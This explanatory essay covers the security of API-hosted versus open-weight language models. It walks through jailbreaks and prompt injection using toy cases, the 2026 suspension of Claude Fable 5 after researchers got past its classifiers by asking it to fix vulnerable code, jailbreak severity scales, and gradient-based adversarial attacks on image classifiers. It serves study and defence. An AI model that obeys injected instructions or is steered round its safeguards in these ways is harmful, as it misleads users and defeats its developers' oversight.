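# Adversarial attacks and the problem of securing poorly understood AI models behind an API

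## Models behind an API and the argument for opening them

A large language model, the kind of program that chatbots and AI agents run on, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some developers publish the model as a file that anyone can download and run. Others keep the file on their own servers and let outsiders use the model over the internet, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. The most capable models are mostly on their developers' servers, although *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best downloadable ones only several months behind. Developers have commercial reasons for keeping the file, and they also cite security, because whoever holds the file decides who may use the model and for what.

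Critics doubt that keeping a model behind an API makes anyone secure. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no person wrote and nobody can read as a programmer reads code, so its weak points are hard to recognise, for its owner as well as for outsiders. Critics argue that restricting access mostly excludes people who might have learned to defend the model. Assessing this argument requires knowing what a model consists of and how much of it a user sees through an API.

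### What a model consists of

Today's language models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. For example, a toy network with two inputs and three weights could first compute a middle value, h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and then an output, y = w₃h. If training sets the weights to w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1 and w₃ = 2, then the inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 give h = 5 and y = 10.

The numbers 3, −1 and 2 are the weights, which the network learned in training and which do not change with the input. The 5 is an activation, an intermediate number the network computes while processing a particular input.

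A gradient lists how much, and in which direction, a small change in each number would change the output. The gradient for the two inputs is (6, −2), so raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.6, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2. The gradient for the three weights is (4, 2, 5). Training uses gradients for the weights. The developer repeatedly measures how wrong an output is and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Someone who wants to alter the inputs and leave the model unchanged can use the gradient for the inputs to see which way to change each one.

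Real networks add a non-linear step between layers and are far larger. GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion weights, and each layer passes 6,144 activations to the next for every word or word fragment the model reads. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its weights and activations.

Someone with the model file has all of this, while an API user has only the "text in, text out" interface that OpenAI (2020) described when it launched its first API.

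| | Through an API | With the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send inputs and read outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Read weights, record activations, compute gradients | No | Yes |
| Train the model further | Only if the developer offers it, and the result stays on the developer's servers | Yes, on any data |
| Strip out the model's safeguards | Not directly | Often |
| Developer can watch the use and cut it off | Yes | No |

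Researchers call the left-hand position black-box access and the right-hand one white-box access. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that an open source model must also come with other essential components, such as code and training data, and with the freedom to use and change them for any purpose.

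### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. They may train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a separate filter over its inputs and outputs. Two kinds of attack matter most for models that people use through an API.

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets past a model's safeguards. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about detective novels, and the developer has trained it never to reveal the culprit. When a reader asks who did it, the chatbot politely refuses. But when the same reader asks for a quiz about the book with an answer key, the chatbot names the culprit in the key. This works because the developer had not foreseen that way of asking, and it doesn't require breaking into a server or changing the model's weights.

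In a prompt injection attack, the user is the victim. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a recipe for lentil soup, and the page's owner has added a line in tiny print telling AI systems to recommend his cookbook. The summary then recommends the cookbook, which the user never asked for. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, and it has no sure way to tell instructions from material it is only supposed to read.

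The same confusion is more serious in an assistant that can send email or spend money. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded falling success rates for prompt injection, but sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

### From GPT-2 to the first API

The idea of hosting a model for safety grew out of a dispute over GPT-2, a model that is tiny by today's standards. The AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, in *Better language models and their implications* in February 2019. AI researchers at the time usually published the models they trained, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the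 decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model.

Hugh Zhang (2019) argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that only some dangerous technologies call for secrecy. Knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout, but a technology that works by deceiving people loses most of its force once they know about it. Zhang said this had happened with Photoshop and thought text generators were the same kind of technology. Eric Zelikman (2019) disagreed in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He pointed out that people learn most of what they know about the world through words, and that people using an online forum cannot simply become sceptical of every comment. He suggested lending the model to non-profit institutions under contract for specific research.

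Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, was undecided about withholding the model, but his may be the most useful contribution to the debate. He estimated that reproducing GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, so withholding it would give perhaps a couple of months of warning, which he thought worth having. However, it would not stop a foreign government that wanted to disrupt an election, and it would keep the model from small organisations. The only practical defence he could see was to use the same tools to detect and counter machine-written propaganda, so the argument that defenders need the model at least as much as attackers do was present from the start.

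OpenAI chose what it called staged release for GPT-2. Its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes how it published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, while selected partners studied the larger versions. By the full release, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. The lack of evidence may mean that the caution was unnecessary, or that the model was too weak to be worth misusing, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The work did not stay secret until the full release. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers reproduced all or part of it during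 2019, including an independent researcher named Connor Leahy. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the price of training a model of that class at around $20.

In June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, through an API instead of releasing the weights. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and hosting made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI wrote that an API felt "inherently safer" than an irreversible release because nobody could predict what people would do with the model. It reviewed each customer's application before launch and cut off harmful uses. It also set up an academic access programme, which by September had tens of thousands of applicants for a very limited number of places.

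OpenAI (2024), in a later comment to a US government agency, described how it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. If those hackers had held the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI seeing them. This is real evidence for hosting, but the safety benefit described in both texts comes from being able to watch users and withdraw access. OpenAI did not claim that an API makes a model any harder to fool.

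### EleutherAI's case for release

A group of programmers and hobbyists on a chat server, including Leahy, had no access to GPT-3. In July 2020 they set out to build a public equivalent and named themselves EleutherAI. According to the group's own history, *EleutherAI* (2022), they wanted such a model to be open to study, partly so that its dangers would not stay hidden from the public.

EleutherAI argued in a 2021 blog post that some important safety research is possible only with access to a large trained model. Interpretability is the clearest example, because it requires a model's weights and activations. Small models are not always an adequate substitute, because some abilities worth studying appear only at larger sizes. GPT-3 had also been in use for a while without catastrophe, so models of that size seemed safe enough to study before more dangerous ones arrived.

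The post also played down the harm of release. EleutherAI estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that simply building a bigger model works. If volunteers with donated computers could use this method, any government could. The percentage is a guess, given without a calculation, but the list of organisations that had already built comparable models lends the point some support.

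EleutherAI also wrote in its post that "Security through obscurity is not security." Security engineers use the phrase to criticize systems that are safe only as long as nobody finds out how they work. EleutherAI applies it to society, which would remain exposed to machine-written propaganda however tightly OpenAI guarded its model. Even if the slogan holds there, it may not hold for hidden flaws in the model itself.

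EleutherAI limited its own argument by saying it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters" (for practical purposes, weights), because no one could know what such a system might be capable of. That would be 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model the group went on to publish. The paper accompanying that release, *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman, Hallahan and colleagues, 2022), listed studies that earlier public models had made possible and complained that GPT-3 was not free to use and that its training data was not public. It also said that the case for release "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances". The leading companies already had stronger models, so the release would mainly help people with less money.

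Leahy was blunter in an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. He said some people thought EleutherAI wanted everything to always be public, but "it's never been our stance." He expected that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and hoped they would be able to keep it to themselves. His argument for releasing models was largely about money. Training a large model is enormously expensive but experimenting on a finished one is cheap, so a single release can supply many poorly funded laboratories. Asked how a hacker should fix a bug inside a model, he replied that nobody knew yet and that someone should try. He did not think the task hopeless, since researchers had already edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and he said it was plainly false that neural networks are complete black boxes. He later founded Conjecture, a safety company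 that chose not to publish its models by default.

The call for open models has since gained much richer backers. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA launched an alliance of technology companies, with EleutherAI among the partners. Washington was then debating whether to restrict such models, according to Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026). NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* calls open models "essential" for cybersecurity. Its main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Closed AI tools could not tell the defenders from the attackers and blocked their forensic work, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. This is a good reason to want open models for defending computer networks, but it has little bearing on whether anyone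 needs them to find and repair the flaws of models.

### The argument in four premises

That second question is the harder one. No single text quoted so far sets out the whole argument for answering yes, but its parts fit together like this:

1. Nobody can say in general what a vulnerability of a large model looks like.
2. An API hides the model but does not remove its vulnerabilities.
3. Building defences requires work on the inside of models.
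4. Outside researchers can do that work only on open models.

**Conclusion:** Open models are needed for defence.

Premise 1 has support from people who work on defending AI systems. Bruce Draper, who ran a programme on protecting AI systems from deception at DARPA, the US military's research agency, said in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6* that the field still lacked a deep theoretical understanding of the threats and their limits. Cryptographers can say how much security a longer key adds, but Draper knew of no equivalent for AI.

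Each premise, though, can be true while the next is false. Even if nobody can describe a model's weaknesses in general, hosting it behind an API might still remove most of the danger, much as a bank limits card fraud by capping withdrawals and watching for unusual ones, without predicting what thieves will try next. Premise 2 supports the argument only if it means that attackers who have only the API can still exploit the weaknesses. Read literally, it is close to a truism, because the weights on the server are the same as those in the download. Whether attackers can exploit the weaknesses through the API, and how difficult that is, has to be measured.

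Even if the weaknesses exist and attackers can reach them, premise 3 may still fail, because a developer can do a good deal without access to the model's activations. For example, it can filter requests and replies, or close an abuser's account.

If defences do require working with a model's internals, outsiders might get access to them without a public release, which would make premise 4 false. OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with partners in the security community months before the public had them, and Zelikman's contracts would have done something similar. Such arrangements, in which chosen researchers see more of a model than the public does but the weights stay private, are now called structured access.

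Even together, the four premises show only that outsiders need open models to do a certain kind of work. They don't show that defence needs those outsiders, since a developer's own staff already have the weights, or which models have to be open. Black and colleagues offered GPT-NeoX-20B as a platform for experiments "whose results might generalize to crucial future work". If such results do carry over to the strongest models, the existing open models may be enough. Anyone who wants the strongest models opened as well has to argue that the results do not carry over, and that defenders would gain more than attackers from being able to download them.

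## What counts as a vulnerability in software and in a learned model

In ordinary software, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a rule the program's makers meant it to enforce. It usually sits in code that a programmer can point to, belongs to a class that security engineers already know, and disappears when someone corrects the code. Critics who say that nobody knows what a large model's vulnerabilities look like mean that most of this description does not apply to such a model.

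The buffer overflow is one of the oldest classes of software vulnerability. Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes of memory for a user's name and copies in whatever the user types, without checking the length. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the program may store the address of the instruction it will run next. An attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully can make the program run the attacker's own instructions.

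Engineers can answer five questions about such a flaw: which rule does it break, where is it, which other inputs trigger it, what would fix it, and how would anyone know that the fix worked? The buffer overflow breaks the rule that a program writes only to memory it has reserved for the purpose. The flaw is in the line that copies the name. Every name longer than 16 bytes triggers it, and no other name does. The fix is to check the length before copying. A programmer can show that the fix works without trying a single attack, because the check prevents any name from being written past the sixteenth byte.

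### The same questions for a jailbreak

The chatbot refused to name the culprit in a detective novel, then printed the name in the answer key of a quiz. It does much worse on these questions.

The chatbot's rule never to reveal the culprit looks as strict as the rule about memory, but no one could write a test that settles every case in advance. If the chatbot tells a reader that the butler spent the night of the murder in Vienna, that detail is harmless in a novel with twelve suspects but gives away the ending in a novel with two.

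No one can locate the flaw either. The same weights produce both the polite refusal and the answer key, and there is no line of code about quizzes to correct. Predicting which other requests would work is just as hard. The developer has to try each one to find out whether the chatbot would name the culprit in, say, a crossword or a school essay.

The developer could train the model to refuse quizzes, or filter out the culprit's name. The training may make the chatbot refuse to write any quiz at all, and the filter will miss a reply that describes the culprit as the man with the parrot. To check the repair, the developer can repeat the attack a thousand times and count how often it still works. That gives a decent estimate for requests like the ones tested, but not for new kinds of requests that readers think of later.

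Prompt injection is a partial exception, because "Do not send email that the user did not ask for" is a fairly clear rule and the outbox shows whether the assistant broke it. The other four answers are as poor as they are for the jailbreak.

### Harm without a definition

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that large language models (LLMs) have made the problems in their field, the study of attacks on machine learning (ML), harder to define, solve and evaluate. In older research on programs that label images, the attacker could change each pixel only by a small fixed amount, and an attack succeeded if the program gave the wrong label, which anyone could check. A jailbreak, by contrast, succeeds if the output is "harmful", a word that has no formal definition.

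Researchers therefore use stand-ins. Early studies searched the output for set phrases, while later ones mostly ask another language model to judge it. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. A defence that filters outputs in roughly the way the judge grades them can also get a nearly perfect score while missing the same attacks the judge misses. Human graders only partly solve these problems, because people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work.

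Jailbreaks have no natural limit on what an attacker can enter, because the developer wants no harmful output whatever the input. For images, it makes sense to limit how much an attacker can change, because enough changes can turn a cat picture into a dog picture, for which "dog" is the right label. Role-play, strings of gibberish and very long conversations have all worked as jailbreaks, and researchers have no principled way to show that they have covered all the possibilities.

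In the paper's simplest example, a user types out a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The model complies, but the user gains nothing they didn't already have, and few people would call this a flaw worth repairing. Whether a harmful output shows a vulnerability therefore depends partly on what the attacker gained from it.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers. A classifier has to output "cat" for some images and "dog" for others, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. They reply that a user can split the forbidden request into questions that each look innocent. That seems right, and it applies to more than bombs, because much dangerous knowledge is ordinary knowledge combined for a bad purpose.

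Their other claim, that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved, fits the newest models less well. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July test that estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two could be jailbroken for under $300 each, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' attacks. The testers may have missed an attack that works. But they ranked the models without a formal definition of harm, so useful measurement does not require one.

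### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A month before that test, Fable 5 had been the subject of a dispute over what counts as a vulnerability. The AI company Anthropic had released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive computer security work. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies, to block dangerous hacking tasks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government bodies, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of forbidden tasks.

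Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, to review Amazon's report, and *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes her findings. The researchers gave Fable code with known vulnerabilities and asked for a security review, which it refused. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it wrote patches, which the researchers turned by hand into scripts for testing the patches. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could in principle use the repairs to find the flaws.

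Amazon called US officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies did too, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that officials brought in the National Security Agency, which believed that attackers could remove Fable's safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, Fortune (2026) reported. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user worldwide that night.

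The two sides give different accounts of that day. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A White House official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the export controls were "a last resort". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving any details of the threat. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not discuss what it tells them.

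The jailbreak may not have been the only motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a separate worry that China had gained access to Mythos. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was driving the decision at all.

Officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic answered that the bypass had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without one. Moussouris agreed and told The Atlantic that the result was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, although she said it was not paying her. About 100 security professionals, including some from Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter saying that Fable was not uniquely good at such work.

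One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. The disagreement was partly about what to measure, since the official was considering everything the model could do without its safeguard, while Anthropic was considering what the bypass had actually obtained. The official's worry is reasonable if one narrow bypass makes a wider one likely, but nobody has published evidence that Amazon's technique led to one.

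Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the position paper on ill-defined problems, was one of the three senior employees whom Anthropic was sending to talks at the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in tests the company had run in the meantime, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. It also reports that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. Every model that Anthropic tested could do this too, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal at stake in the results, though the open letter says much the same about the other models' ability to find flaws.

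Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. But the classifier stops more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how many more. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* mentions a letter from Lutnick saying that Anthropic had also accepted conditions, agreeing to look for security risks in the models, deal with them and report malicious activity to the government.

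Moussouris had written that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong if fixing means blocking the technique in the report, but largely right about the harm, which falls on programmers trying to repair ordinary bugs. The length check on the 16-byte name does no such harm, because it rejects no legitimate user whose name fits.

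Anthropic later explained what Fable's classifiers are supposed to stop. It considers fixing simple flaws benign. It considers finding flaws that other models or tools can already find low-risk, although the classifiers still block a large share of such requests. It wants to prevent Fable from being used to find flaws that other widely available models would struggle to find. This rule is unusual because whether an output breaks it depends partly on what rival models can do at the time. Fable's weights don't contain that information, so publishing them would not have settled this dispute.

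Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests as what it calls a safety margin. A user who gets the model to answer one of these requests has bypassed a safeguard but may still be far from getting the dangerous help it is meant to prevent. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safety margin, and the government treated them as if they had obtained dangerous help.

### Scoring an invented jailbreak

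The dispute left the industry wanting an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version at the start of July (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria to assign it a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

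Suppose a model normally refuses to look for security flaws but agrees whenever users say it is their birthday. Someone posts the trick on a public forum. It works on the first attempt and for dozens of kinds of flaw, but the model finds only flaws that free scanning tools also find.

| Criterion | What reviewers ask | The birthday trick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero, because free scanners find the same flaws |
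| Breadth | On how many targets and tasks does it work? | High |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort does it take to get from the trick to a working attack? | Fairly high, because it needs no skill with prompts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the trick? | Full score, because it is already public |

The trick ends up at level 0 because, under the draft's rules, a zero for capability gain stops the scoring, regardless of the other criteria. If the same trick of mentioning the birthday led the model to find flaws that no other tool can find, the capability gain would no longer be zero. Reviewers would then add up all four scores to get a level, which they could later raise but not lower.

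Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored as serious. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would also score level 0. The scale's principle is sound, since it also explains why a request to repeat a harmful text is uninteresting, although a company invites suspicion when it designs a scale during a dispute over its own product and then gets the lowest score. The scale would also have given the two sides something to check, because a government reviewer who thought Fable offered more than other models could have run the same code through those models and scored the finding higher.

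Reviewers may raise a jailbreak's level if, among other reasons, it exploits a basic ability and has no quick fix. Moussouris described Amazon's finding in similar terms, although a score of zero for capability gain would seem to end the assessment before reviewers could raise the level.

Other proposals use different criteria. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, also considers how dangerous the output is, how widely the jailbreak works and how far it can spread. It adds "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in long conversations or an AI agent's extended work. It also recommends that the government have a standing process for reproducing jailbreaks and testing them on other companies' models. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework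 grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) that software companies use.

### Disputed bugs and rough scores in ordinary software

The existence of CVSS suggests a reply to the critics, which is that software security has always managed without perfectly clear definitions or reliable measures of severity. Vendors argue with researchers about whether some behaviour is a bug or a feature. Many flaws are also less clear-cut than a buffer overflow. For example, each step of a password-reset procedure can be sensible while the procedure as a whole lets a stranger into someone's account.

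CVSS scores, which rate a flaw from 0 to 10, are also rough. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article by a security practitioner in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes them as a poor guide to which flaws to repair. The scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is important. Research cited in the article found that choosing repairs by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS. The article still argues that the industry was right to build systems like CVSS and that AI developers should do the same.

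This is a convincing reply about severity, because it is unreasonable to expect jailbreak scores to be more precise than software scores have ever been. Some of AI's shortcomings are also organisational. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers dispute the severity of what outsiders report and set their own timetables for repairs, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Software companies once behaved in much the same way, and AI developers could improve without understanding their models any better.

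Software and learned models are less comparable in how easily a flaw can be located and a repair confirmed. Two engineers who disagree about how serious a buffer overflow is can still agree on the faulty line and the check that fixes it. Severity scores are tolerable in software partly because engineers use them only to order repairs they already know how to make. A jailbreak score ranks a technique, and a developer who blocks that technique may leave much of the underlying weakness in place.

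Resilient Cyber likens jailbreaks to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects, say, a surname. SQL injection also persists, but programmers know how to prevent it by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats a surname as a command. Today's language models have no equally firm separation between instructions and other text. Resilient Cyber concedes that ordinary language makes this boundary harder to draw.

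The same article cites a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Software has a similar limit. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given nontrivial behaviour. People can still write secure programs because it is possible to prove things about particular programs, as in the argument about the seventeenth byte. Such a proof needs a precise rule and code simple enough to follow, and a chatbot that must not be "harmful" has neither.

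Premise 1 of the critics' argument therefore holds for models in general, but people can still recognise particular weaknesses. Amazon's researchers found one, and Anthropic blocked it within weeks using a separate classifier. The hard parts were agreeing on whether the weakness mattered and knowing what other attacks might work.

The vagueness of "harmful" is not the whole problem, because defenders also struggle on tasks where everyone agrees what a mistake is. When a program labels pictures, it either calls a cat a cat or it doesn't, and researchers can set a limit on how much an attacker may change the picture. Rando and colleagues recommend more work on problems with such clear rules because progress on them is measurable, but they report that this one remains largely unsolved after a decade of research.

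## Adversarial examples in image classifiers

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat or dog. Researchers have had full access to the classifiers they study almost from the start. If access to the weights were enough to find and repair the weaknesses of neural networks, it should have been enough for image classifiers.

### The definition and the first demonstrations

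A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, x, which give the brightness of every pixel in each colour on a scale from 0 to 1. Let f(x) be the class it predicts, and let δ be a list of changes, one for each number. The altered picture x + δ is an adversarial example if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

An adversarial example is a picture that has been changed by no more than a small limit ε (epsilon) and that the classifier now assigns to a different class. Researchers usually start from a picture the classifier gets right, so a different prediction is a mistake.

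Researchers commonly measure the size of the change in two ways. The maximum norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single number, so a limit of 0.01 lets an attacker move every number by up to 0.01. The Euclidean norm (ℓ₂) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which works like ordinary distance.

The definition assumes that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this definition matches real threats poorly. Someone disguising a malicious program, for example, doesn't care how different it looks as long as it still runs. They defend limiting the size of the change because the limit makes claims about defences testable, and because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

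Spammers were disguising their messages to get past filters years before anyone studied similar attacks on neural networks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) showed how to find such disguises systematically by following a classifier's gradient. In their first demonstration, they altered a handwritten 3 until the classifier read it as a 7, although it hardly looked like one.

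Biggio and colleagues' second target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting certain keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file. A linear classifier, which multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results, missed nearly all the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks seemed much more resistant, but mainly because their gradients were close to zero over large regions, which left the attack with no direction to follow. When they also steered the files towards typical harmless ones, the attack worked far better on the networks.

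In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found adversarial examples in deep networks for image recognition (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign a wrong class of their choice. They got AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, to label several unrelated pictures "ostrich". The changes averaged less than two brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to see even with the two pictures side by side.

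They also compared these changes with random noise. One of their networks misclassified only 1.64% of ordinary handwritten digits in a test. When they added adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, it misclassified every digit, including those it was trained on. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the training digits, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of them. Separately trained networks also misclassified some of the adversarial images, an effect called transfer.

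### The fast gradient sign method

Searching for the smallest change takes a lot of computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the classifier's weights, y is the correct class, and J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so the attacker moves every input value by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss.

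The toy network with two inputs had an output of 10 and an input gradient of (6, −2). To raise the output while changing each input by at most 0.1, an attacker adds 0.1 to the first input and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The output rises by 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

That is a modest effect, but a photograph has far more than two inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results, and that a positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". An attacker may change each number by 0.01, which is about two and a half brightness levels out of 255. To push the total down, the attacker lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative one. Each change moves the total by only 0.0005, but they all push in the same direction:

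150,528 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 75

Now suppose someone changes every number by the same amount but chooses each direction at random. About half of the changes raise the total and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.2

If a photograph of a cat has a total of 10, a random change would have to be about 50 times its typical size to make the classifier label it a dog, and the chance of that is less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰. An attacker can get the same result by moving about a third of the numbers by one brightness level, which is less than the full allowance.

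Real linear classifiers fail in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images. After they changed each pixel by 0.25, which left the digits legible to people, it misclassified 99%. They derived the added pattern directly from the signs of the classifier's weights, and people could not readily see how it related to 3s and 7s.

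A neural network is more complicated than one long sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found in 2019 that networks are less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones, so the example shows how small changes add up but doesn't fully explain why networks fail. The method still worked on networks. One kind of network misread under 1% of ordinary digits but 89.4% of the altered ones, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

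Ordinary testing is poor at finding such failures because it measures how often a model goes wrong on inputs that nobody chose to fool it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. In the linear example, a tester who adds random noise would find the classifier extremely stable to that noise, but an attacker who can follow the gradient can search for a failure directly.

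### Adversarial training

An obvious remedy is to include altered pictures, with their correct labels, in the training data. Without such training, a network tested by Goodfellow and colleagues misread 89.4% of adversarial digits. A network trained with random changes of +ε or −ε to each pixel still misread 86.2%, while one trained on pictures made with the fast gradient sign method misread 17.9%.

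The 17.9% applies only to the single-step attack that the network had practised on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that when the limit on changes was fairly large, networks trained in this way had no resistance to an attack that took several steps. They had learned to handle one narrow set of alterations. Mądry and colleagues therefore wrote down what a trainer should aim for, whatever the method of attack:

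min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the innermost part of the formula, an attacker takes each training picture x, with correct class y, and chooses the permitted change that makes the loss L as large as possible. E averages these worst-case losses over all the pictures, and the trainer looks for the weights θ that make this average as small as possible. Ordinary training leaves out the attacker's step and minimises the average loss on the unaltered pictures.

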